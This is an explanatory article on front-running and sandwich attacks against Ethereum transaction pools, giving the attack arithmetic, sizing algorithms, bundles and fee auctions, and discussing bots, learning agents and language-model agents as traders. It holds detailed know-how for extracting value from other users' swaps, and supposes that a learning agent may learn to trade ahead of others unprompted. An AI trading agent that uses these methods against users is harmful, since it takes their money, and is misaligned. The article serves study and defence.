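# Front-running and sandwich attacks on public transaction pools, and what they show about AI trading agents that exploit other agents' orders

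## Pending transactions, automated exchanges and the bots that watch them

Front-running and sandwich attacks profit from an order that another trader has placed but the market has not yet carried out. Stockbrokers practised front-running long before trading was computerised. It took a new form on public blockchains, which are ledgers kept by many computers with no central operator, because anyone who connects to the network can read the waiting orders. Automated traders buy just before a waiting order and sell just after it, copy it, or crowd it out, and the person who placed it usually gets a worse price or no trade.

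Most of the research concerns Ethereum and blockchains built on the same design, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Mancino and Sevim, 2026). Ethereum handles payments but also runs programs called smart contracts, some of which are exchanges. Bitcoin mainly handles payments, and the problem is small there. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, attributes the difference to incentives, because people reorder transactions only when they can gain from it.

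### From the wallet to the block

Suppose a user wants to exchange 1,000 USDC, a token designed to hold the value of one US dollar, for WETH, a token that represents ether, Ethereum's own currency. The user's wallet, the program that manages the keys to the account, turns the request into a transaction. According to the Ethereum project's reference page *Transactions*, this is a short message containing the sender's address, the address of the exchange's smart contract, the fee offered and a data field. The first four bytes of the data field identify the function to run, here a swap, and the rest specifies the tokens, the amount and the least the user will accept in return, say 0.25 WETH. The user signs the message with a private key. The signature proves who sent the message and prevents anyone from altering it, but does not hide its contents.

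The wallet then passes the transaction to one of the network's computers, which relays it to the others. Each computer keeps a list of transactions it has received that are not yet in a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger about every twelve seconds. These lists make up the mempool, which ESMA compares to a waiting room. The swap may spend only seconds there, but that is long enough for a program to act on it.

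Searchers are traders, nearly always programs, that scan the mempool for profitable opportunities. A searcher can read the whole pending swap, including the minimum of 0.25 WETH, and can run the transaction on its own copy of the ledger to see the result. It cannot see what rival searchers will bid for the same opportunity. If the swap looks worth exploiting, the searcher sends one or more builders a sealed bid and a bundle, which is a group of transactions in a set order that must go into the block together or not at all.

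Builders assemble whole blocks from transactions in the public mempool, bundles from searchers, and transactions that users have sent them privately. A builder decides which of these to include and in what order, looking for the arrangement that earns the most money. It then offers the finished block, with a payment, to the validator whose turn it is to propose the next block.

Validators deposit ether for the right to propose and approve blocks. The network's rules let the validator that proposes a block decide the order of its transactions, but in practice it normally chooses among blocks offered through a relay, an intermediary that both the validator and the block builders trust. The relay shows the validator each block's value and a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, and reveals the contents only after the validator has signed. The validator therefore usually takes the block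 with the highest payment and commits to an order of transactions it hasn't seen.

Validators follow this division of labour by custom, and the protocol does not require it. A validator may still build its own block, though ESMA cites a 2023 estimate that between 85% and 95% of Ethereum blocks since November 2022 had come through MEV-Boost, the software that connects validators to relays. *Glamsterdam*, another of the Ethereum project's pages, describes a planned upgrade that would write the hand-off between builder and validator into the protocol and remove the need for a trusted relay. The upgrade has not reached the main network. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 developers had set a trial for 15 December but no date for the main network launch.

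### Why the place in the block matters

On a stock exchange, the earlier of two orders at the same price generally trades first. Ethereum has no such rule, because transactions reach different computers at different moments and, as ESMA points out, a decentralised network has practically no way to give each one a precise timestamp that nobody can manipulate. Whoever builds the block can therefore choose the order of the transactions in it, and payment takes the place of arrival time in deciding that order.

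Part of that money is the transaction fee. Every operation on Ethereum uses "gas", a unit of computing work, and the sender pays for each unit in two parts. The protocol sets a base fee, which it destroys on payment, and the sender adds a priority fee, or tip, which goes to the validator. In an example from the reference page *Gas and fees*, a simple payment uses 21,000 units of gas, at a base fee of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei per unit. The sender pays 0.000252 ether, of which the validator keeps 0.000042. A higher tip improves the chance of getting into the next block and can also buy a place ahead of other transactions in that block. Searchers bid for position through tips and payments to builders, often giving up most of their revenue to win.

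A transaction's position in a block matters mainly because prices on an automated market maker (AMM) change as the block executes. An AMM is an exchange in the form of a smart contract. It holds a pool of two tokens that other people have deposited and trades with anyone at a price that a formula derives from the amounts in the pool, instead of matching buyers with sellers. When the user pays in USDC and takes out WETH, the pool has more USDC and less WETH, so the formula raises the price of WETH for the next buyer. The larger the order is relative to the pool, the more the price moves. The Ethereum project's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* gives the example of someone buying 10,000 units of a token called UNI, a purchase large enough to raise the price noticeably, and a searcher can calculate the approximate effect in advance.

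Because of the same mechanism, the user cannot know the final price when signing. Other people's trades may reach the pool first and move the price, even without ill intent. Users therefore set a slippage tolerance, which Uniswap (2025), the developer of one of the best-known AMMs, defines as the largest price difference a trader is willing to accept between submitting a swap and its execution. If the quote was 0.2525 WETH and the user tolerates a shortfall of 1%, the wallet writes a minimum of about 0.25 WETH into the transaction. If the pool would pay out less, the contract cancels the swap. Uniswap's developer documentation also describes a time limit, which cancels a swap that has been pending too long.

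If the tolerance is zero, the slightest movement in the pool cancels the trade, and the user still owes a fee because Ethereum charges for computing work whether or not a transaction succeeds. A generous tolerance gets the trade through but allows a poor price. The limit also sits in the data field, where anyone can read it, a drawback that an ordinary user is unlikely to think of. It protects the user from any price below 0.25 WETH, but every searcher can see that the user will accept any price down to that amount. On this order, the gap between the quote and the limit is about ten dollars.

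### Front-running with and without a client

The word "front-running" comes from brokerage. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 50,000 shares. The broker knows that an order of this size will push the price up, so it buys some shares for itself first, then fills the client's order at the higher price and sells its own shares at a profit. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, forbids this in *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, a rule that dates from 1987. ("Block" here means a large order, generally 10,000 shares or more, not a block in a blockchain.) The rule covers a broker that trades while it has important non-public information about an imminent block order. Another FINRA rule, *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders*, forbids a broker holding a customer's share order from trading on the same side for its own account at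 a price that would have satisfied the customer, unless it immediately fills the customer's order at the same price or better.

On this account, the broker's conduct is wrong because the broker uses knowledge that the market does not have and because it owes the client loyalty. Neither reason applies easily to a searcher that sees the swap in the mempool and trades ahead of it. The order is publicly visible, and the searcher has no client, has accepted no instructions and does not know who the user is. Under the FINRA rule, information about a large order counts as public only once the whole trade is complete and reported, when nobody can get ahead of it, whereas on a public blockchain the order becomes public before it executes.

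ESMA rejects the argument, made by some, that front-running in the traditional sense cannot exist on a blockchain. It points out that access to information and control over the sequence of transactions are both unequal. The operator of a wallet application, or of the computer through which a user submits transactions, learns of an order before the rest of the network, and whoever sequences the transactions in a block briefly has a monopoly over that sequence. This objection is persuasive for those intermediaries, whose position resembles a broker's. It is weaker for an independent searcher that reads the same mempool as everyone else and pays for its place in the block, though ESMA adds that many users may not know a public mempool exists. The economic effect on the victim is the same in all these cases, but the law may treat them differently. In the blockchain literature, "front-running"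 has come to mean trading ahead of a known order to profit from its effect on the price, whatever the relationship between the parties.

Back-running, the counterpart of front-running, is trading immediately after an order to profit from the resulting price. Mancino and Sevim treat the two as the basic parts of most other strategies. A sandwich attack uses both, with one trade just before a victim's order and another just after it. Arbitrage needs only back-running. The trader waits for a purchase to push the price on one exchange out of line with another, then trades to close the gap.

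The general term for the profit at stake is maximal extractable value, or MEV: the most that anyone could earn, beyond the normal block reward and fees, by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Mancino and Sevim put it formally. Let s₀ be the state of the ledger before the block and A the set of available transactions. Then

MEV(s₀, A) = the maximum of profit(s₀, σ) over every ordering σ of every subset of A.

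The definition covers leaving transactions out, since a subset may omit some of them. To capture a sandwich attack, A must also include trades that the extractor could add itself, and ESMA explicitly lists insertion alongside reordering and censoring. The formula gives a maximum, and searchers, builders and validators collect less than that because they compete, pay fees and miss opportunities.

MEV also includes activity that isn't wrongdoing, such as arbitrage, which brings prices on different exchanges back into line. The "M" originally stood for "miner", after the parties who ordered Ethereum's transactions until validators replaced them in September 2022. Philip Daian and colleagues coined the term, but Mancino and Sevim trace the warning about the practice to August 2014, a year before Ethereum opened. An algorithmic trader using the name pmcgoohan wrote on Reddit that miners would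 be able to trade before and after other people's pending orders.

### Bots, learning agents and language-model agents

Three kinds of software can do the trading, and discussions of "AI traders" often run them together.

A bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The most notorious example is jaredfromsubway.eth, a sandwich bot on Ethereum. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) cites research that linked it to roughly 70% of the network's sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can only infer the bot's rules from its trades, but those trades were regular enough for someone to design a trap around them. The trap worked by getting the bot to do, in Torpey's words, "what it always does".

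A learning agent develops its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher reward. For example, a program might start by placing random orders on a simulated exchange, receive its profit or loss as the reward after each round, and after many thousands of rounds settle on the orders that earned the most. The programmer chooses the reward and the permitted actions but doesn't write a strategy. If buying ahead of other traders is profitable in the simulation, the program may learn to do it even though nothing in its code mentions the practice.

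A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide what to do and to act through tools or a wallet. A user might tell it to keep half of some savings in ether. The model looks up the balances, works out that it must swap 1,000 USDC for WETH, then composes and signs the transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys such agents, from those that only read blockchain data to those that sign transactions on their own. An agent may respond differently to the same input each time, but the ledger executes whatever it signs exactly and irreversibly. Algithami warns that agents must treat the public mempool as hostile, and worries chiefly that the agent will be the victim.

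Today's searchers are mostly bots. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* and ESMA both describe searchers as running algorithms to detect opportunities and bots to act on them, but neither counts how many use machine learning. The record of sandwich attacks is therefore evidence more about automation than about AI. It shows that fixed rules are enough for these attacks when orders are visible and prices follow a known formula. It doesn't show what a more capable program would do in a market where neither is true.

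For a sandwich attack to pay, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The attacker can see the victim's order before it executes, or can predict it. The mempool provides the sight of it. A trader with regular enough habits might give the order away without any mempool.
2. The attacker can calculate the order's effect on the price. An AMM's formula is public, and so is the limit in the victim's transaction.
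3. The attacker can trade both before and after the order. A bundle secures this, and ESMA considers a sandwich in a single bundle free of execution risk. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* rates sandwiching as riskier than arbitrage, because an arbitrageur can buy and sell within one indivisible transaction and a sandwich needs two with the victim's in between.
4. Nothing makes the attempt too costly. The costs include fees, the bids that rival searchers force up, losses when an attack misfires, and any penalty that a court or regulator can actually impose on someone it is able to identify.

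## How a sandwich attack makes its profit

To size a sandwich attack, a searcher needs the two balances in the AMM's pool, the pool's fee, and the victim's transaction, which states how much the victim is paying in and the least they will accept in return. The arithmetic shows why a slippage tolerance exposes a trade to attack and why many small trades escape it.

### The constant-product rule

The most common type of AMM keeps the product of its two balances constant. If a pool holds x USDC and y ether (ETH), then before and after every trade, leaving fees aside,

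x · y = k.

A trader who pays in q USDC raises the first balance to x + q. The second must therefore fall to xy/(x + q), and the trader receives the difference:

ETH received = y·q / (x + q).

Real pools also charge a fee, which goes to the liquidity providers, the people who deposited the tokens. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, give the version for a pool that takes a fraction f of the amount paid in, 0.3% in the case of Uniswap's second version:

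ETH received = y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q).

Suppose a pool holds 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH. A very small purchase costs 2,000 USDC per ETH. Ignoring the fee, 100,000 USDC buys 47.62 ETH at an average price of 2,100 USDC, because the order itself raises the price as it executes. *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) calls this increase "expected slippage", and the wallet's quote already includes it. The slippage tolerance covers only "unexpected slippage", which comes from other people's trades and which a sandwich attack causes on purpose.

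### Three trades and one limit

Let v be the amount the victim pays in and s the victim's tolerance. Without a fee, the attack goes as follows:

1. Front-run: the attacker buys ETH with a USDC. The pool now holds x + a USDC and less ETH, so the price is higher.
2. Victim's trade: the victim pays v and receives xyv / ((x + a)(x + a + v)), which is less than the quoted yv/(x + v). This purchase raises the price again.
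3. Back-run: the attacker sells the ETH from step 1 at the price the victim has just pushed up.

If the victim is selling ETH, the same attack works in the other direction.

The victim's transaction goes through only if it yields at least (1 − s) times the quote. Putting the two expressions for the victim's ETH together gives the condition

(x + a)(x + a + v) ≤ x(x + v) / (1 − s).

The left side grows with a, so there is a limit to how large the front-run can be before the victim's transaction fails. When the victim's trade is small relative to the pool, this limit is about s·x/2, so a 1% tolerance lets the attacker put in about 0.5% of the pool's USDC balance.

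The gain follows from looking at the pool at the end. The attacker has sold back all the ETH it bought, so the only ETH missing from the pool is what the victim received, and the constant-product rule then fixes how much USDC the pool must hold. Whatever remains of the victim's payment belongs to the attacker. If the attacker uses the whole tolerance, this amounts to

gain = s·v(x + v) / (x + s·v),

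which is a little more than s·v when the trade is small relative to the pool. The formula matches the one in Heimbach and Wattenhofer's proof. With no fee and no limit (s = 1), it gives the attacker the victim's entire payment.

### The example in numbers

In the pool of 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH, a victim swaps 100,000 USDC with a tolerance of 1%. The victim is quoted 47.62 ETH and will accept no less than 47.14 ETH. Solving the condition above gives a front-run of 10,321 USDC, which buys the attacker 5.13 ETH. The victim then receives exactly the minimum, and the price for a very small purchase rises to about 2,227 USDC per ETH. The attacker sells its 5.13 ETH for about 11,371 USDC, making a profit of just under 1,050 USDC, or about 10%, within a single block.

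A 0.3% fee changes little. The attacker pays it twice, once on each leg, at a cost of some 65 USDC in all. Cutting the tolerance to a tenth, by contrast, cuts the gain to a tenth:

| Pool fee | Tolerance | Largest front-run (USDC) | Victim's quote (ETH) | Victim receives (ETH) | Attacker's gain before gas (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 10,321 | 47.619 | 47.143 | 1,049 |
| 0.3% | 1% | 10,337 | 47.483 | 47.008 | 982 |
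| none | 0.1% | 1,025 | 47.619 | 47.571 | 105 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 1,027 | 47.483 | 47.435 | 98 |

Fees also limit the size of the front-run, since on a very large one they eventually cost more than the extra price movement brings in. Heimbach and Wattenhofer show that the best front-run is the smaller of the amount that exhausts the victim's tolerance and the amount that would maximise profit if there were no tolerance. In this example, the profit-maximising amount is about 32 million USDC, sixteen times what the pool holds. A victim who set no minimum would pay 100,000 USDC and receive less than a fifth of one ETH. At any ordinary setting, the victim's tolerance limits the front-run before fees do.

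Searchers use programs to choose the size of the front-running trade. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with three steps. First, a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates, finds the largest front-run that the victim's slippage limit allows. The program then checks whether an attack of that size would be profitable and stops if it would not, since a smaller one would not be profitable either. Finally, a ternary search, which narrows the range by thirds, looks for a slightly better amount nearby. This last step is necessary because the exchange's program works in whole units and rounds its divisions, so the profit curve has small steps.

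In one example, a victim sells 40 ETH for SAI, a dollar-linked token, in a pool holding about 7,378 ETH, and accepts slippage of up to 0.5%. The attacker profits most by putting in 18.59 ETH and getting back 18.68 ETH. After 0.01 ETH in transaction fees, the attacker earns about 0.08 ETH, worth $11.74 at the time.

### Which trades are too small to attack

The attacker in that example tied up more than 18 ETH to make less than a tenth of one, and a somewhat smaller victim would have left it with a loss. The break-even point has a simple approximation. A purchase of v raises the pool's price by a fraction of about 2v/x, so an attacker who has bought a USDC worth of ETH beforehand gains about a · 2v/x. It pays the fee on both legs, about 2f·a. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if

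v > f·x.

For an ordinary sandwich to be profitable, the victim's trade must exceed the fee rate times the pool's balance of the token the victim is selling. In the example pool, with a 0.3% fee, that minimum is 6,000 USDC. A higher slippage tolerance doesn't lower it.

Gas raises the bar. With the largest permitted front-run, about s·x/2, the gain before gas is roughly s(v − f·x). If the attacker's two transactions cost G, the victim must be larger than

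f·x + G/s.

If the attacker's two transactions cost 5 USDC, trades of up to about 6,500 USDC are not worth attacking when the victim's tolerance is 1%, and the limit rises to about 11,000 USDC when it is 0.1%. For the ETH–SAI pool, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the smallest trade worth attacking is exactly 24.26 ETH, while the approximation gives 24.1. They also replayed 158 days of Uniswap trading and found that 7,793 of 105,161 transactions, or 7.4%, would have been worth attacking, assuming transaction costs of 0.01 ETH.

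The same small order can be safe in one pool and exposed in another. A swap of 1,000 USDC is far below the threshold in a pool with 2,000,000 USDC, but above it in any pool with less than about 333,000 USDC, if gas is cheap enough. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) finds sandwich attacks far more profitable in shallow pools, and suggests that this may explain why they are so common with newly created tokens. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found the highest potential revenues in the deepest pools. These findings are compatible because a deeper pool leaves the attacker less profit on a trade of a given size, but can also absorb much larger trades before the price puts traders off, and larger trades are worth more to an attacker.

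### Choosing the tolerance

If the attacker's gain is roughly proportional to the tolerance, the obvious defence is to set a very small tolerance, but then more swaps are cancelled. Zhou and colleagues point out that with a tolerance of zero, a pool could carry out only one trade per block.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer turned this trade-off into a rule. They first prove that the attacker's gain can't exceed the victim's loss, valuing that loss at the pool's price just after the victim's trade. The loss is at most the tolerance times the size of the trade, and the attacker must pay for at least two transactions. Any tolerance below

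s_a = 2b / (size of trade),

where b is the network's minimum charge for one swap, therefore makes an attack unprofitable. They then estimate a second value, s_r, below which cancelled swaps would be expected to cost more than an attack. For this they use the pool's price movements over the previous 2,000 blocks. If s_r is smaller than s_a, the trader sets the tolerance just under s_a and is safe from sandwiches at an acceptable risk of failure. Otherwise the trader uses s_r and accepts that an attack may pay.

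They tested the rule by simulating trades of 10 to 100,000 dollars in each of 120,000 blocks from January 2021, in eight Uniswap pools, with b set at 4 dollars. For a 10,000-dollar trade, the rule gives a tolerance of just under 0.08%, whereas Uniswap's interface at the time suggested 0.5% for every trade. In the busiest pool, USDC–WETH, the fixed setting left 119,747 of the 10,000-dollar trades open to attack and the rule left none. However, 6,814 trades failed at least once under the rule, against 253 under the fixed setting. The average cost per trade, including failures, was about 1.40 dollars under the rule and 51 dollars under the fixed setting. The rule worked less well for 100,000-dollar trades in that pool, where 101,371 remained open to attack. The fixed setting was needlessly strict for very small trades, since a 10-dollar trade could have used a tolerance of almost 80% without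 making an attack worthwhile.

These savings are probably overstated because the simulation leaves out the pool's own fee. It counts a trade as attacked whenever the tolerance times the trade size exceeds the cost of two transactions. By the approximation above, a 0.3% fee alone protects a 10,000-dollar trade in any pool with more than about 3.3 million dollars on the side the trader pays into. The rule also depends on transactions being expensive. If a swap cost 10 cents instead of 4 dollars, the safe tolerance for 10,000 dollars would be 0.002%, and in a busy pool ordinary price movements would cancel many of the swaps. But the main finding, that no single percentage tolerance suits all trades, doesn't depend on these details.

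### A machine-checked proof that the attack is optimal

Both studies assume that the attacker makes one purchase before the victim's trade and one sale after it. In *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean*, Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2025) proved that no other sequence of trades earns more in a simplified AMM. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

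An attacker has infinitely many possible sequences of moves, so the most it can gain, called the maximal extractable value (MEV), can't be found by checking them all. The method instead assigns to every state of the system a guess at the most the attacker can still gain from there. It then requires a proof that some sequence earns the guess for the starting state, and a proof that no single move earns more than the amount by which it lowers the guess. Adding up these limits over any sequence shows that the total gain can't exceed the starting guess, so that guess is exactly the MEV.

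For a pool with one pending swap, the attacker's optimal strategy is to trade until the victim would receive exactly the minimum the swap allows, let the swap execute, and then trade until the pool's price matches the price elsewhere. The front-run is the same as in the example above, but the final trade is larger. Suppose ETH trades at 2,000 USDC on other exchanges. In the front-run, the attacker pays 10,321 USDC for ETH worth 10,268 USDC elsewhere, a temporary loss of 53 USDC. After the victim's purchase, the attacker sells 52.3 ETH, most of it from its own holdings, until the pool's price is back at 2,000 USDC. In total, the attacker earns 5,714 USDC.

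Most of that profit comes from arbitrage that doesn't require front-running. A trader who left the victim alone and only did the arbitrage afterwards would have earned 4,762 USDC, because the victim's large order pushes the pool's price well above the market's. The sandwich adds 952 USDC, the market value of the 0.476 ETH that the victim fails to receive. The ordinary sandwich gains more, 1,049 USDC, only because it also takes about 97 USDC from the arbitrageur who would have come next. The same trade can thus include both an attack and a useful price correction, which makes it harder to measure how much MEV is harmful.

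The proof holds under strict assumptions. The pool charges no fee and accepts only swaps, although earlier work had shown that combining deposits with swaps can increase the profit. Gas costs nothing, prices elsewhere stay fixed, amounts are real numbers with no rounding, and the attacker has unlimited funds. The mempool contains a single swap from an honest user, with a minimum above zero. With a minimum of zero there is no best attack, because the attacker could always take slightly more. Bartoletti and colleagues argue that several pending swaps only require repeating the strategy, but the theorem covers only one. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (2026) concentrates on single swaps and doesn't extend the result to sandwiches in pools with fees. For pools with fees, Heimbach and Wattenhofer's conventional proof gives the best front-run size, but only among attacks made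 up of one purchase and one sale of the same tokens.

### Pools that concentrate liquidity

Uniswap's third version complicates the arithmetic. A simple constant-product pool uses all its deposits at every price, but in this version each liquidity provider chooses a price range, and the deposit is in use only while the price is within it. The boundaries of these ranges lie on a fixed grid of prices called "ticks", each 0.01% above the last.

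While the price stays between two boundaries, the pool behaves like a constant-product pool, usually one much deeper than its deposits would suggest. Heimbach and colleagues describe this with "virtual reserves", the balances an ordinary pool would need to offer the same prices. When a trade pushes the price across a boundary, some deposits become inactive and others become active. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025) sets out how each crossing changes the amount of active liquidity and therefore the virtual reserves.

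A searcher therefore can't use one formula for the whole attack. The front-run, the victim's trade and the back-run may each cross several boundaries, and the searcher has to know how much liquidity lies behind each one and calculate each stretch separately. A slightly larger front-run can change the profit abruptly where liquidity thins out. In *EVAGE*, a study of a system in which language models write MEV bots, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe that hand-written scripts often struggle with these calculations, and that the errors lead to cancelled transactions and wasted gas.

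Concentrated liquidity also changes how much the attacker can gain. If the example pool were ten times as deep around the current price, with virtual reserves of 20,000,000 USDC and 10,000 ETH, and still charged 0.3%, the smallest swap worth attacking would rise from 6,000 to 60,000 USDC. Against the same 100,000 USDC swap, the attacker would need a front-run of about 100,000 USDC to gain about 400 USDC. In the shallower pool, a front-run of 10,337 USDC gains 982 USDC. A lower fee would reduce the minimum swap size worth attacking.

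### Several victims in one sandwich

A searcher may also sandwich several pending swaps in the same direction, with one purchase before all of them and one sale after. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (2024) calls this a "multi-layered burger" and distinguishes it from the "Dagwood" sandwich, which uses several front-running transactions and a single back-run. Each additional victim's swap pushes the price further in the attacker's favour.

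Sandwiching several swaps together also makes it harder to stay within each victim's slippage limit, because the earlier victims' trades worsen the later victims' prices, as does the front-run. Two swaps of 100,000 USDC in the example pool, both quoted at the same moment with a 1% tolerance, couldn't execute one after the other even without an attacker, because the first would reduce what the second receives by about 9%. Wen and colleagues' system replays the whole series of swaps with front-runs of various sizes and uses the first size that leaves every swap valid and the attack profitable, which isn't necessarily the best one.

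Attacking several swaps together matters most when the swaps are small. In the example pool, attacking a single swap of 5,000 USDC would lose money because it is below the 6,000 USDC threshold. If the attacker combines two such swaps, both with a tolerance of 1%, the first uses up about half of the second's margin. That leaves room for a front-run of about 5,000 USDC, which gains the attacker about 20 USDC before gas. A trader who concludes that an order is too small to attack can therefore be wrong if another order is pending at the same time.

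### Liquidity added for a single trade

Concentrated pools also allow "just-in-time" liquidity, which has the same before-and-after structure as a sandwich attack but takes money from the pool's other liquidity providers instead of the trader. A searcher sees a large swap coming, deposits tokens in exactly the price range that the swap will use, collects most of the trading fee, and withdraws the deposit immediately afterwards. *The Paradox Of Just-in-Time Liquidity in Decentralized Exchanges* (2023) gives an example in which a pool has 10,000 dollars of liquidity in a narrow range and a swap is about to pay a fee of 100 dollars. A searcher who adds 90,000 dollars to that range for the duration of the swap takes 90 dollars of the fee, leaving 10 dollars for the existing providers.

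The person making the swap usually benefits, because the pool is deeper at the moment of the trade and the price moves less. The other liquidity providers, who keep their money in the pool, lose the fees on the most valuable trades. The searcher also takes a risk, because its deposit is the other side of the swap, leaving it with more of the token the trader was selling and less of the one the trader was buying. Wen and colleagues say the searcher must balance the fee against this change in holdings when sizing its deposit, since too small a deposit earns little of the fee and too large a deposit loses more on the change in holdings than the fee brings in. *Strategic Analysis of Just-In-Time Liquidity Provision in Concentrated Liquidity Market Makers* (2025) counted cases in only one pool, a USDC–WETH pool on Uniswap, and found the practice uncommon there, with 6,829 such swaps among about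 a million transactions in the first half of 2024.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier described the reverse manoeuvre, in which a liquidity provider withdraws its tokens just before a large swap. This makes the pool shallower, so the trader gets a worse price. After the swap, the provider puts the tokens back and evens out its holdings. In their example, a trader buys 100 ETH with a slippage tolerance of 0.5%. A provider that withdraws about 27% of the pool gains up to 0.28 ETH, whereas it would have earned 0.08 ETH in fees by leaving its deposit in place.

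### How a bundle removes most of the risk

All these calculations assume that the transactions execute in the intended order with nothing in between. Before bundles existed, attackers tried to get that order by adjusting their fees. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026), which examines networks where attackers still can't use bundles, explains why the back-run is harder to place than the front-run. An attacker can get to the front of a block by paying the highest priority fee, but the back-run has to come after the victim's trade, so it needs a lower fee than the victim's. Other people's transactions with fees between the attacker's two can then execute in between as well.

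Zhou and colleagues measured the difficulty by attacking their own trades on the main Ethereum network, in a tiny pool and without bundles. Of 20 attempts, 11 worked as planned. In eight, the back-run ended up in a later block than the victim's trade. One failed altogether, after the victim's transaction had spent less than two seconds in the mempool.

A late back-run leaves the attacker holding tokens bought at a raised price while others are free to trade. If the victim's swap never executes, the attacker has to sell at a loss. In the example with a 0.3% fee, buying ETH with 10,337 USDC and selling it straight back would cost about 62 USDC plus gas, even if nobody else had moved the price. Rival attackers can also spoil each other's attacks, because the first front-run to execute uses up the victim's whole slippage tolerance and a second would cancel the victim's trade.

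A bundle removes these outcomes because it contains the victim's transaction as well as the attacker's two. If the victim's swap has already executed, or a rival's bundle has taken it, the bundle can't be included, so the attacker buys nothing and pays no gas. If the bundle is included, the attacker keeps about s(v − f·x), minus gas and its bid for the position.

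## Buying a place in the block, copying transactions and keeping them out

Bidding for position can cost a searcher most of what a sandwich attack earns. In Ethereum's first years, searchers bid by raising the fees on publicly visible transactions. Today most of them send sealed bids to builders. The change moved much of the profit from searchers to the parties that control transaction order, without helping the victims.

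### Bidding in the open

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded the public auctions as they happened for *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). The ledger omits bids that their senders later replaced, so the researchers modified Ethereum's software to log pending transactions and ran it in several data centres for nine months.

One auction began on 15 November 2018, when someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, apparently by entering the wrong price. Anyone could buy the token from another seller and sell it to this person within a single transaction, turning about 0.14 ether into 0.93, a gain of 0.79 ether ($267).

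Two bots bid against each other by raising their transaction fees. The first offered 25.10 gwei per unit of gas. The second offered 25.00 gwei 1.6 seconds later and almost immediately raised its bid to 28.75. Within a tenth of a second, the first bot responded with 28.81. To raise a bid, a bot sent its transaction again with the same serial number and a higher fee. The ledger accepts only one transaction per serial number from each account, so miners kept the version that paid more. In less than 14 seconds, the first bot sent 42 versions of its transaction and the second sent 43.

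The block that ended the auction included bids from about five seconds in, 134.02 gwei from the first bot and 133.76 from its rival. The winner paid 0.015 ether in fees and kept 0.77. The rival's transaction was in the same block but failed because the mispriced order was already gone, and it still cost about 0.0045 ether.

Bids that arrived too late for the block went as high as 8,856 gwei. The first bot's last bid was 7,716 gwei, and winning at that price would have cost 0.87 ether, more than the trade brought in. Such a bid can still be rational because the loser also pays. If the bot had lost with its previous bid, it would have paid about 0.2 ether, whereas winning with the higher bid would have left it with a net loss of less than 0.1 ether.

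Most auctions were less costly for the bidders. Daian and colleagues counted only trades that gained in every token they involved, on a limited set of exchanges, and still found more than $6 million in revenue. Across 138,948 such trades, the winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue. Most opportunities attracted only one bot, but when several competed, the winners still kept more than half on average.

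The researchers explain this partly as cooperation without communication. Over time, the bots began raising their bids by little more than 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software would pass on. Blocks arrived at random moments, about 15 seconds apart on average, so two bots taking turns making small raises each had a chance of holding the top bid, at a low price, when the next block came. If one bot raised its bid sharply, the other would respond by bidding until no profit was left. The researchers prove that, with delays like those measured on Ethereum, neither of two bots following this rule gains by breaking it. They claim only that the bots' behaviour moved towards this kind of cooperation, not that they cooperated perfectly.

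### The danger to the ledger

The auctions also harmed people who had no part in them. Mancino and Sevim note that failed bot transactions filled up blocks and that ordinary users had to pay higher fees to compete with the bots. The main concern in *Flash Boys 2.0*, however, was the security of the blockchain.

Blockchains that rely on miners, as Ethereum then did, stay stable because miners earn more by adding to the newest block than by replacing it. The reward for a block was 3 ether at the time, but one block held an arbitrage trade that brought in 101.6 ether, along with 0.022 ether in ordinary fees. Any other miner had a reason to produce a competing version of that block and take the trade for itself. It could leave some of the fees unclaimed to attract other miners to its version, which is called an undercutting attack.

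A "time-bandit attack" rewrites past blocks to profit from trades already made. Suppose $1 million worth of a token trades on an AMM over 24 hours at $1, and the price then rises to $3. An attacker who rewrites those 24 hours can make itself the buyer in every trade and gain $2 million. In March 2019, renting enough computing power to do this cost an estimated $1.78 million, which would have left a profit of about $220,000.

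That calculation no longer applies to Ethereum. Validators replaced miners in 2022, so rented computing power no longer gives anyone control of the ledger, and blocks now become final after a short time. This rules out rewriting a day of trading, but there is still an incentive to fight over the newest block when it contains an exceptional profit opportunity.

### Two sealed auctions

Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become the norm once validators replaced miners. Traders would know in advance who will propose each block and roughly when, so they could bid privately and at the last moment. Ethereum now has two such auctions, one inside the other, every twelve seconds. Searchers bid for places in a builder's block, either with a priority fee or with a direct transfer to the builder, and pay only if their bundle is included. When two bundles sandwich the same swap, the builder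 normally takes the one that pays more. Builders in turn bid for the validator's signature on their block. The winning builder keeps the difference between what searchers and users paid it and what it paid the validator.

Duschang, in *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*, points out that builders may not all receive the same bundles, so their blocks differ in value. This favours builders that are already large. A builder that frequently wins attracts more transactions, which let it pay validators more and win even more often.

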